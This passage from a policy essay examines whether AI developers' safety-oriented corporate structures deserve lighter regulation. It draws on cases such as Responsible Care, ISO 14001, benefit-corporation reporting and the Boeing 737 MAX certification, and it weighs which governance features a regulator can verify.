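A safety committee can have the legal power to halt a release but not see the test results until the morning of the launch. A company with such a committee might meet a written condition for lighter regulation without being any safer. The fourth premise of the case for lighter regulation is that rewarding a structure does not turn it into a formality, and companies could make that premise false in three ways.

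The committee that hears too late is a hypothetical example of form-over-substance compliance, in which a company meets the letter of a condition without the behaviour it was meant to ensure. In *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End*, Marquis (2025) accuses real AI companies of something similar. He calls their use of public benefit corporation (PBC) status "ethics-washing" and argues that it has helped them avoid closer oversight. PBC status hasn't exempted any company from a duty under the state laws on frontier AI, though it may have reduced the political pressure for stricter laws.

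xAI, one of Marquis's examples, illustrates later reversal, in which a company satisfies a condition at approval and then changes its structure. Marquis, a management professor, still described xAI as a public benefit corporation in July 2025, 14 months after it had dropped that status. OpenAI's attempted reversal, a 2024 plan to end its nonprofit's control, was public. These cases show that a qualifying structure can disappear, but neither is an example of cheating a regulator, because neither company was receiving regulatory relief for its structure.

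The remaining danger is that a company persuades the people writing the rules to define a qualifying structure as the one it already has. Suppose trustees elect three of a developer's seven directors, and its lobbyists convince a legislature to set the minimum at three. The developer then gets lighter regulation without changing anything, and an inspector would find no violation.

### Why form and practice come apart

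Sociologists have long argued that an organization's official structure may have little to do with its daily work. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) proposed that organizations adopt many structures because outsiders regard them as proper. A formal evaluation office, for example, can bring an organization legitimacy and money whether or not anyone uses its findings. If the structure would interfere with the work, the organization keeps the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. It also avoids close inspection because that would expose the gap.

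A company's safety structure can become decoupled from its practices without anyone lying. The people who set up a safety board may believe in it while the engineers carry on as before. Regulatory relief gives companies another reason to adopt the structure, and if that relief means fewer inspections, it also makes decoupling harder to detect.

The law professor Kimberly Krawiec made a related argument about legal liability in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). American law often treats a company more leniently if it has an internal compliance programme, but courts and regulators struggle to tell an effective programme from a cosmetic one. Companies therefore have reason to adopt whatever programme will look good enough. Krawiec warned that this leads to too little deterrence and a lot of spending on programmes that may not work. She also pointed out that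 legislators leave gaps in the law, and that companies and the lawyers and consultants who sell compliance services help fill those gaps in ways that suit themselves.

*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer that an employer had treated people fairly because it had structures such as a grievance procedure, without examining whether those structures worked. They deferred most when the plaintiff had little power and when they had to rule on aspects of the organization they couldn't observe directly.

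Both conditions could hold in AI. The people at risk from a dangerous model are scattered members of the public who take no part in the proceedings, and a regulator can't directly observe whether a lab's managers would stop a profitable release. Edelman's work also suggests that a tailored definition can develop without lobbying. Employers adopted grievance procedures, their lawyers cited them, and judges gradually came to treat common practice as what the law required.

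### The chemical industry's Responsible Care code

Responsible Care is the best-studied case of companies adopting a safety code without enforcement. The chemical industry's main American trade association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Every member was required to adopt the code. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent.

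The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and sent the association a yearly self-assessment signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the assessment, and the association had expelled no company for falling short. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". California's law similarly lets AI developers write their own safety frameworks, although the state can penalize developers that don't follow them.

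In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used mandatory EPA emissions reports from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. One possible reason is that membership gave them some protection, since after an accident they could say they had followed the industry's accepted practice.

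In King and Lenox's simpler comparison, members also improved more slowly than non-members. When the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after the code began than before it, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it.

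A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join. It followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. A company joins on behalf of all its plants, so pressure on one plant can bring the others into the programme. For instance, if local politics in New Jersey made Dow Chemical more likely to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana would become a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. Comparing plants on this basis, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee.

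In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 7 to 9 percent. The average plant was cutting such pollution by about 6 percent a year, so joining would have cancelled roughly a year of progress. The programme led a small group of plants to pollute less, but a much larger group to pollute more. These findings apply to the pre-2002 code, which had no outside certification.

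### Certificates, reports and compliance programmes

Outside certification helps, but companies can also adopt a certified standard on paper without following it in practice. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, requires a company to set environmental goals, train staff, audit itself and correct its failings. It sets no limit on how much a plant may pollute. The company usually hires an outside auditor to certify that its system meets the standard.

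Olivier Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007) found that the ISO 14001 system at nine certified organizations was often largely ceremonial, with documents and procedures only loosely connected to everyday work. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann's *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011) found that certified plants in the United States varied in how thoroughly they applied the standard. The thorough ones had better environmental results, but a regulator that looked only at the certificate would have treated all the plants alike.

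Benefit corporations have often failed to meet even a simple reporting requirement. Most states that recognize them require them to publish a yearly report on the good they have done. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (Murray, 2015) covers 123 benefit corporations formed by the end of 2012 in California, Hawaii, New York and Virginia. When Murray looked for their reports in July 2014, 100 of the companies were still active, and only eight of those had one. Murray contacted the 24 companies without a website within a week, so that word wouldn't spread and prompt them to write a report. Two replied, and both admitted they had none.

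The problem persisted as the form spread. Wilburn and Wilburn (2019), in *Benefit Corporations*, examined 1,530 companies and found that most had not published a report. Those with excellent reports had either focused on social responsibility before they adopted the form or held a private certificate. This fits the idea that the legal form attracts some responsible companies without making the others responsible.

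Some companies may have taken on the duty without meaning to. NH Business Review's *B Corp's paperwork puzzle* found that more than two dozen New Hampshire benefit corporations had missed the deadline for their first report. The state's benefit corporations included pizza shops and convenience stores, and very few had mentioned any social or environmental good in their founding papers. Nobody seems to have checked, as with the charities that won approval on a short form. Most states set no specific penalty for failing to report.

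Frontier developers have far more lawyers than a small business, and Anthropic published its first benefit report voluntarily, so a regulator would probably have little trouble getting reports from them. But the reports could still be poor. In *Mandatory ambiguity*, Lucas, Scheve and Gehman (2026) scored every report that Minnesota's benefit corporations filed from 2016 to 2024. Certification by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies against its own social and environmental standard, made the reports longer and better.

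In criminal sentencing, officials judge a company's internal safeguards only after something has gone wrong. Since November 1991, federal guidelines have let judges reduce a convicted organization's fine if it had an effective programme to prevent and detect crime. The guidelines give each organization a culpability score, which normally starts at 5, and an effective programme lowers it by 3 points. With a base fine of $10 million and no other changes to the score, the recommended range falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million.

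Only 11 of the 4,946 organizations that federal courts sentenced over 30 years received this credit, according to *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022). Almost 90 percent had no programme. Roughly 500 did have one, but most of them received no credit. Some could not have received it, because judges don't use the guidelines' fine rules in every case. Judges used them in 36 of 110 cases in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations*. One of those 36 organizations received credit, and the other 35 had no programme.

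These numbers show that a reward on paper can be very hard to obtain once officials ask whether a compliance programme worked, but they can't show that corporate compliance programmes are a sham. Grilli and colleagues interpret them instead as a sign that lacking a programme may contribute to prosecution. Prosecutors also consider compliance programmes when they decide whether to charge a company, so companies with good programmes, or merely persuasive ones, may settle without ever being sentenced. And 70 percent of the sentenced organizations had fewer than 50 employees, which makes them a poor guide to large companies.

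### When companies keep their commitments

Companies sometimes do what they promise. The EPA reduces or waives penalties for a company that finds its own violations, reports them promptly, corrects them and takes steps to prevent more. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) uses this policy to examine whether compliance improved at industrial plants after they committed to self-regulation. It covers American plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003.

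Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

The finding about surveillance counts against the AI proposal. If surveillance makes companies keep their commitments, then inspecting a company less in return for a commitment makes that commitment less credible. The finding about threats is harder to apply, because Short and Toffel studied threats and the proposal offers a reward. A company that adopts a safety structure mainly for the reward may or may not be as half-hearted about it as one that acts under pressure.

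In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, the same two researchers found that reporting one's own violations was a reliable sign of later compliance among plants with clean records, but they found no such evidence for plants with worse records. A regulator would therefore be wise to ask for a good record as well as a good structure, although a new AI developer would have little record to show.

Two 2005 studies of ISO 14001 by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash are also encouraging. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* examined more than 3,700 American plants and found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. *Covenants with Weak Swords* covered about 3,000 plants and found that certified plants reduced their emissions more than others did. Both studies tried to account for the possibility that better-run plants are more likely to join.

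These averages are compatible with the evidence of decoupling, since thorough adopters can raise the average while others do little. The contrast with Responsible Care, which lacked the outside audits that ISO 14001 had, suggests that such audits matter. But the two programmes differed in other ways, including which industries they covered, so audits may not explain the whole difference.

### What makes a condition harder to game

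A company is less likely to adopt a safety structure that exists only on paper if someone checks how the structure works and getting caught costs more than the regulatory relief was worth. Suppose relief is worth 10 a year. A genuine safety structure costs a careful company 6 and a careless one 14, while a paper version costs either company 2. If the regulator checks, it always detects the paper version, withdraws that year's relief and imposes a penalty of 10. The table shows a company's average gain or loss from each choice.

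| Chance of a check | Paper version | Genuine structure, careful company | Genuine structure, careless company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6 | +4 | −4 |
| 30% | +2 | +4 | −4 |
| 50% | −2 | +4 | −4 |

At a 10 percent chance of a check, even the careful company does best with the paper version. At 30 percent it chooses the genuine structure, but the careless company keeps pretending until the chance exceeds 40 percent. If a company caught pretending lost only the relief, the chance would have to exceed 80 percent. Most of the schemes for trusted traders and safe workplaces resembled this weaker version, since their harshest sanction was usually removal from the scheme.

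King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice shared its assessment of a plant with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can investigate and punish. The nuclear industry also had few companies, as frontier AI does, and limited competition, which frontier AI lacks.

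A company may also abandon a genuine structure after a regulator has inspected it, which calls for a different defence. Regulators could deal with formal reversals by suspending relief when voting rights change, much as bank regulators do after a change of control. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) notes that Delaware also lets a PBC add protections to its charter, and a regulator could require protections that make the structure harder to abandon. The same article warns that investor pressure can lead a company to give up its social goals in practice without amending anything, so notice of legal changes would not be enough.

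### Why a small field invites tailored definitions

Having few companies to oversee makes it easier to detect empty forms and later reversals, but it also makes tailored definitions more likely.

The economist Mancur Olson, whose work King and Lenox draw on, argued that small groups find it easier to act together because each member gets a larger share of the benefit. Suppose a favourable definition would save the industry $40 million, and lobbying for it costs $5 million. Among 1,000 equal companies, each would save $40,000, so none would pay for the campaign alone. Among four, each would save $10 million, so any one of them would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign.

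A definition can also single out one company without naming it. If a law required a nonprofit that alone appoints every director, OpenAI would qualify and Anthropic would not. If it required trustees with no financial stake in the company to elect at least three directors, Anthropic would qualify, but OpenAI would not, because its foundation owns about a quarter of the company. Both rules sound reasonable, and with only two well-known examples available, even a legislator whom nobody had lobbied would probably write something close to one of them.

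Industry can help write such a rule without capturing it. When the Sentencing Commission was deciding what should reduce a convicted company's fine, it set up a working group of private defence lawyers and heard from manufacturers and the Chamber of Commerce, but also from federal agencies and academics. Its definition of an effective programme was so strict that almost no company has qualified for the reduction, and in 2004 the commission tightened it further by adding duties for boards and training for senior staff.

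Frontier developers that don't qualify for lighter regulation would have reason to fight a definition written for a rival. Google and Meta have the money to do so, and their objections could show that a condition requires nothing of the rival. But they might instead ask for a definition loose enough to include themselves, and then every large developer would get lighter regulation without having to change.

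## False reassurance

McDonnell and Rozenshtein write that the greatest risk of unusual governance at AI labs may be that it lulls regulators into providing too little oversight. This can happen even when a structure is genuine and useful, because regulators may still overestimate its effect.

This danger bears on two of the five premises. The first, that relief gives up little safety, is about checks the regulator drops on purpose. The second is that the reward doesn't dull vigilance, and it covers attention that fades without anyone deciding to reduce it.

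Two of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 later took a harder line than the two law professors. In *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) recall joining the board cautiously optimistic that OpenAI's structure could be a model for other companies. They came to believe that self-governance can't reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they argue that if any company could have governed itself successfully, OpenAI could. In a passage quoted in TIME, they add that without external oversight this kind of self-regulation will end up "unenforceable", even with the best intentions.

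Toner and McCauley had held the legal power that a safety-oriented structure gives its directors, and they found it insufficient. They had recently lost a fight for control of the company, and one failure can't show that every structure will fail. Still, their view fits the evidence that industrial plants kept their commitments more often when regulators watched them closely. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would keep some oversight of the preferred companies, so the dispute is over how much is needed.

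### A worked example

Suppose there are 100 labs, half of them careful and half careless. Forty of the careful labs and 20 of the careless ones have a mark of trust, such as an approved corporate structure. Serious faults occur in 5 percent of the careful labs' releases and 20 percent of the careless labs'. If every lab releases one model, the 60 marked labs produce six faulty models on average, a rate of 10 percent, and the 40 unmarked labs produce 6.5, a rate of about 16 percent. The mark is therefore informative about the risk of a serious fault.

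Suppose the regulator gives marked labs light checks, which catch half of all faults, and unmarked labs full checks, which catch 90 percent. A marked lab then lets a fault through in 5 percent of its releases, about three times the rate of roughly 1.6 percent for an unmarked lab. Light checks would have to catch about 84 percent of faults to make the two rates equal.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

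| Change to the example | Faults let through by marked labs | Faults let through by unmarked labs | Share that light checks must catch for the two to be equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 1.6% | 84% |
| Careful labs have faults in only 1% of releases | 3.7% | 1.5% | 79% |
| Only 10% of careless labs hold the mark | 3.3% | 1.7% | 74% |
| Every careful lab and no careless lab holds the mark | 2.5% | 2.0% | 60% |
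| Light checks catch 75% of faults | 2.5% | 1.6% | 84% |
| Full checks catch only 70% of faults | 5.0% | 4.9% | 51% |

The quality gap between light and full checks matters most. Light checks miss five times as many faults as full ones, so marked labs would need a fault rate one-fifth as high to make up for it. Even a perfect mark can't achieve that here, because careless labs have only four times as many faults as careful ones. Raising the catch rate of light checks from 50 to 75 percent protects the public from marked labs as well as a perfect mark would, and is probably easier.

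The last row of the table favours relief, because a regulator whose full checks are poor loses little by relaxing them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein's doubts about regulators' expertise suggest that this could be true of AI. But relief would sacrifice little protection only because the existing oversight provided little, and it would sacrifice much more as soon as the regulator improved.

These figures assume that light checks keep working as well as the regulator intended. Suppose the regulator designs them to catch 84 percent of faults, but inspectors who trust a lab start accepting its explanations and catch only 60 percent. Marked labs would then let faults through in 4 percent of releases instead of 1.6 percent, even though the rules had not changed.

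### Boeing and delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft design meets safety standards before anyone can fly it commercially. The law lets it delegate much of this work to qualified people outside the agency, including the manufacturer's employees. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees during the development of the 737 MAX. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw their work.

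The current form of delegation dates from 2005. Before then, the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing appointed them, and its managers handled most communication with the FAA. The case shows what can happen when a regulator relies on a group inside a company to represent the public. Because Boeing is an ordinary corporation, the case doesn't test whether special ownership makes a company safer.

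The 737 MAX had new flight software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software repeatedly on two flights, and both planes crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how the FAA delegated more and more of the plane's certification to Boeing. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91.

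In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees designated to act for the FAA knew about the test. No rule required them to tell the agency, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

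In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to the software from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the request didn't learn about the redesign until after the first crash.

Other inquiries were less critical of the FAA. The transportation secretary appointed a panel of aviation experts, the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) called delegation "appropriate and effective" and concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the certification process. It also noted that the FAA had kept approval of the flight control system, including MCAS, for several years and delegated it only near the end of the process. The panel found no evidence that less delegation would have changed the outcome,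 according to public radio station KCUR. However, the panel described its work as collaborative and said it was not an official investigation.

The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the process. But it found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's arrangements didn't give its designated employees enough independence. These findings are compatible with the Special Committee's. The FAA could keep formal authority over the software for years and still misjudge it, because the agency depended on Boeing for the information.

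### The defence of delegation

Supporters of delegation argue that no agency could do all this work itself. Aircraft have become too complex, and the people who know a design best usually work for its manufacturer. Delegated certification is the standard method around the world, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification*. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

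The system also had an excellent safety record. The Special Committee reports that deaths on US air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 fiscal year to 0.6 in 2019. Technology, training and procedures improved over the same period, so delegation doesn't account for the whole decline, but it didn't prevent a large gain in safety.

That record may also have contributed to the failure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that past success had made both Boeing and the FAA complacent. Two months after the second crash, the FAA's acting head was still telling foreign officials that American airlines had suffered one passenger death in ten years. The figure was accurate, but it was weak evidence of the safety of a new plane with new software. An AI developer's record is similarly weak evidence of the safety of its next model.

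### What the FAA withdrew and restored

In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. These certificates confirm that each finished plane is safe to fly and are separate from design approval. The FAA withdrew the same authority for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems.

Congress changed the FAA's system of delegation but kept it in place. According to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*, a December 2020 law gave the FAA direct approval of the company employees who act on its behalf and required it to appoint safety advisers to work with them. The law also made it illegal for manufacturers to unduly pressure these employees.

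The pressure seems to have continued after the law passed. In February 2024, an FAA expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's staff, including some who acted for the FAA, doubted that they could report safety problems without retaliation. According to a statement at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that April, Boeing had reorganized the unit in a way that reduced the opportunity for retaliation, but interference was still occurring. The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

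The FAA took back the job of issuing final certificates for Boeing's 737 MAX planes in 2019, but this did not solve Boeing's production problems. A final inspection can miss faults that workers introduced much earlier. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA then limited 737 MAX production to 38 planes a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*.

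The FAA gradually restored Boeing's authority to issue certificates. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them for some planes in alternating weeks (FAA, 2025). Over eight months, the FAA saw comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own. On July 17, 2026, it gave its reasons for returning the authority for all 737 MAX and 787 planes, and it did so three days later (FAA, 2026).

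This was a much better test than the FAA had before the crashes, because Boeing and the agency were judging planes from the same factories over the same months. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, so its staff may have been more careful than they will be later. An AI regulator could do the same by having a developer and an outside evaluator take turns testing models. The regulator would learn more slowly, because even a busy developer releases models far less often than Boeing delivers planes.

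### Who may be reassured

FAA managers seem to have trusted Boeing more than their technical staff did, and they sometimes overruled their own engineers and sided with the company. In an internal survey that ended in February 2020, 54 percent of respondents in the FAA's certification service said that the agency did not delegate appropriately. Only a quarter of the staff in the wider safety organization responded, and they did so after the crashes, so the figure may exaggerate earlier doubts. Similarly, Silicon Valley Bank kept satisfactory governance ratings for years despite known weaknesses, and most of the workplaces where employees died kept their trusted status.

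Legislators can be reassured too. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that Congress had encouraged the FAA to delegate. A law enacted in October 2018, the month of the first crash, directed the agency to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation. After the crashes, Congress turned to safety and repealed two of that law's main streamlining provisions.

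The evidence about legislators and AI is much thinner. McDonnell and Rozenshtein recount that Altman assured the Senate he owned no part of OpenAI. In 2024, reporters wrote that he might receive 7 percent of the company, a figure he called "ludicrous". Ownership facts that reassure legislators at a hearing can later change, but nothing suggests that Altman's assurance made senators less willing to regulate.

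Customers may care about stability rather than safety. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. TIME reports that he told them it couldn't, partly because even the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust owe duties to its stockholders. Clients who depend on a company want to know that its board won't disrupt it, while a safety regulator may want a board that can take drastic action, so the same structure can't fully reassure both. This is only an anecdote, and it doesn't show that any customer checked Anthropic's models less carefully because of its structure.

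Companies' staff were often more worried about safety than their managers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of responding employees who acted for the FAA perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the 737 MAX programme knew about the survey but told congressional investigators that undue pressure was not a significant problem. The safety researcher Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, while its nonprofit still controlled the company, and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A regulator that talks only to directors and senior managers could therefore miss what their staff know. Confidential staff interviews would be an inexpensive check to keep, even for a trusted lab.

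### Whether relief frees inspectors for riskier companies

Defenders of relief can reply that a regulator can't fully check every lab. Suppose that, in the example of the 100 labs, the regulator can do only 40 full checks and must give the other 60 labs light ones. If it chooses the 40 at random, about 4.3 faulty models get through. If it fully checks the 40 unmarked labs, about 3.7 do. The mark is useful here, even though more faulty models still get through from marked labs than from unmarked ones.

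However, full checks for all 100 labs would let through only about 1.3 faulty models. There are so few frontier developers that an AI regulator could probably give all of them full checks. If five developers each released four major models a year, the regulator would need to do 20 full checks. Even if each check took ten people a month, about 17 full-time inspectors could do them all.

The argument for freeing inspectors is stronger if the government is short of expertise rather than money. It might have only a few people who can evaluate a frontier model, and it may struggle to hire more at public salaries. Lighter regulation of one lab would then make a real difference to oversight of the others, but only if the others weren't already getting full checks.

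Where inspectors should go also depends on how much harm a fault at each lab could do. In the example, a full check at an unmarked lab catches about 1.6 times as many additional faults as one at a marked lab. If a fault at a marked lab would do more than about 1.6 times as much damage, the scarce inspectors should go to the marked labs instead. The difference in damage could easily be that large in AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs best known for safety-oriented structures, are also among the leading developers.

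The FAA plans to have inspectors spend more of the time it saved by letting Boeing issue certificates again on looking for problems earlier in Boeing's manufacturing process. This approach works even if a regulator oversees only one company, because the inspectors stay there. An AI regulator could similarly stop repeating a trusted developer's routine final tests and use the time to examine how the developer trains its models and uses them internally before release.

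## Which structural features a regulator can verify

A regulator needs good reasons to trust a developer before it stops repeating that developer's routine tests. The second premise of the case for lighter regulation is that a regulator can verify a company's structure, but this is true of only some parts of a structure. A purpose clause takes a minute to read, while it may take months inside a company to learn whether a safety committee's objections ever affect what the company does.

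### Five criteria

A structural feature is a sound basis for relief to the extent that it meets five criteria:

1. An outsider can observe it.
2. The company can't change it quickly or secretly. xAI's benefit status failed this test.
3. It bears on decisions to train or release models.
4. It costs a careless company more than a careful one. Otherwise both will adopt it, as in Spence's model of diplomas.
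5. An outsider can tell whether the company has used it.

The grades below assume that a company seeking lighter regulation must open its internal records to the regulator, as banks do. Without that access, several grades would be lower.

| Feature | Observable | Hard to change | Bears on releases | Costs careless companies more | Use leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBC purpose clause | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
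| Nonprofit or trust that elects most directors | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Trustees' financial independence | Partly | No | Partly | No | No |
| Safety committee that can stop a release | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety chief and internal audit that report to the board | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Protected whistleblowing | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
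| Pay not tied to launches | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Outside consent for charter changes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Government-appointed directors or observers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

A regulator would verify each feature differently, and a company that wanted to keep the feature on paper could get round each one differently.

| Feature | Document or test | Easiest way round |
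|---|---|---|
| PBC purpose clause | Charter and current state record | Treat the balancing duty as a formality |
| Nonprofit or trust that elects most directors | Charter, trust agreement, voting agreements, election records | Choose friendly trustees or leave seats empty |
| Trustees' financial independence | Sworn statements of holdings and income | Offer a trustee a job later |
| Safety committee | Time the committee received test results, compared with the release time | Send the results too late |
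| Safety chief and internal audit | Reporting lines, dismissal terms, budget, follow-up of findings | Let the chief executive choose the people or starve the budget |
| Protected whistleblowing | Exit contracts and confidential staff interviews | Dismiss the critic for "poor performance" |
| Pay not tied to launches | Bonus plans and share awards | Pay in shares that rise after a launch |
| Outside consent for charter changes | Signed agreement and a yearly search of state records | Leave the charter alone and change the practice |
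| Government directors or observers | Board papers and attendance records | Settle the matter before the meeting |

### Purpose clauses, directors and trustees

A public benefit corporation's purpose clause is the easiest feature to confirm and the least useful. Ortutay notes that the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade are also public benefit corporations. The form therefore has no particular connection with AI safety. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. In its yearly public benefit report, Anthropic (2026) assesses itself against five goals, ranging from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. A regulator could confirm that the report exists, but would have no standard for judging whether the company had kept to its purpose when doing so was expensive.

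The power to elect directors matters more, and a regulator can't establish who holds it from the charter alone. Among the exhibits to Anthropic's S-1, Rijo found two irrevocable proxies that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote two charities' shares. The regulator would have to collect every such proxy and voting agreement, and the record of each election. Even then, it would know only who can replace the directors. Trustees who never use that power, or who appoint people the managers suggest, leave much the same records as trustees who are satisfied with how the company behaves.

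Financial independence is harder still to confirm. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of Ben Bernanke's appointment to the LTBT that its trustees hold no equity in the company. A regulator could verify that through sworn statements, but not what a trustee hopes to earn later. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job influenced him as a trustee. But a regulator couldn't rule that out from any document, and other trustees now know that such a move is possible.

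If a company gets lighter regulation because its trustees are independent, a waiting period before they can take a paid job there would help protect that independence. Since 2004, US law has barred a bank's senior government examiner from taking a paid job at that bank for a year after leaving. Trustees could accept the same restriction, and a regulator could check compliance against the company's payroll.

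Requiring outside consent for charter changes protects the other features. OpenAI owes two attorneys general advance notice, which is weaker than having to get their permission but much better than letting them find out afterwards. But a consent rule also makes a poor structure harder to improve if the regulator has approved one.

### Safety committees

A committee that can halt a release comes closest to what the proposal needs, because it has direct power over the dangerous decision. It is harder to establish how the committee fits into the company's routine. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a delegate decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The foundation's committee can step in, but by then it may have to overrule a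 chief executive who has already approved the release.

An inspector with no skill in machine learning could measure how real that power is by noting when the committee received the test results, how long it had before the release, what it asked for and what the company did in response. If a developer makes only 12 releases in a year, the inspector should examine every one, because a small sample could miss violations. If the developer bypassed its committee on three of the 12, an inspector who examined four at random would have a 25 percent chance of missing all three.

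If a safety committee has never objected to a release, a regulator can't easily tell whether it is working. Suppose a working committee objects to one release in ten, and a committee that exists for show never objects. A working committee would still have a 28 percent chance of reviewing 12 releases without an objection. A regulator that began with even odds should therefore put the chance that the committee is for show at 78 percent after 12 releases without an objection, and at 98 percent after 36. But this assumes that managers don't anticipate objections. If they fix problems early because they expect the committee to find them, a committee that never objects may be the most effective kind. Drafts and earlier test results would help the regulator distinguish the two cases by showing whether the company changed the model before the committee reviewed it.

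The company can also narrow what counts as a release. It might call a new model an update to an old one, or use it internally for months before the committee sees it. A regulator would need a definition that covers internal use and large training runs. It could then compare the committee's records with the summaries of risks from internal use that California requires.

### Whistleblowers and pay

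A regulator can check the agreements departing employees must sign more easily than any other part of whistleblower protection. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms under which former staff could have lost their vested shares for criticizing the company. A regulator that had read those contracts would have known about the problem before the press did. Retaliation during employment is harder to see, because a manager can pass over a critic for promotion and give another reason. Counting complaints doesn't help much, since employees may not complain because the company is safe or because they are afraid. Confidential interviews are the best available test, and the surveys of Boeing's employees show how much such interviews can reveal.

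California's SB 53 already bars retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns and, generally, to report those concerns to directors every quarter. A state shouldn't give a company lighter regulation for something the law already requires of its rivals, so only stronger protection, such as covering contractors or paying for independent legal advice, could qualify a company for it.

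Rules on pay are weak because a company can remove every bonus linked to a launch date and still pay its staff mostly in shares, which rise in value when a launch goes well. Rijo lists Anthropic's equity plans, severance terms and directors' pay among the exhibits, so a regulator can read them. It would usually find that the people deciding on a release have a financial stake in the outcome. Frontier developers couldn't easily stop paying in shares, because they would lose engineers to rivals, but they could pay a few people differently, starting with the safety chief and the auditors.

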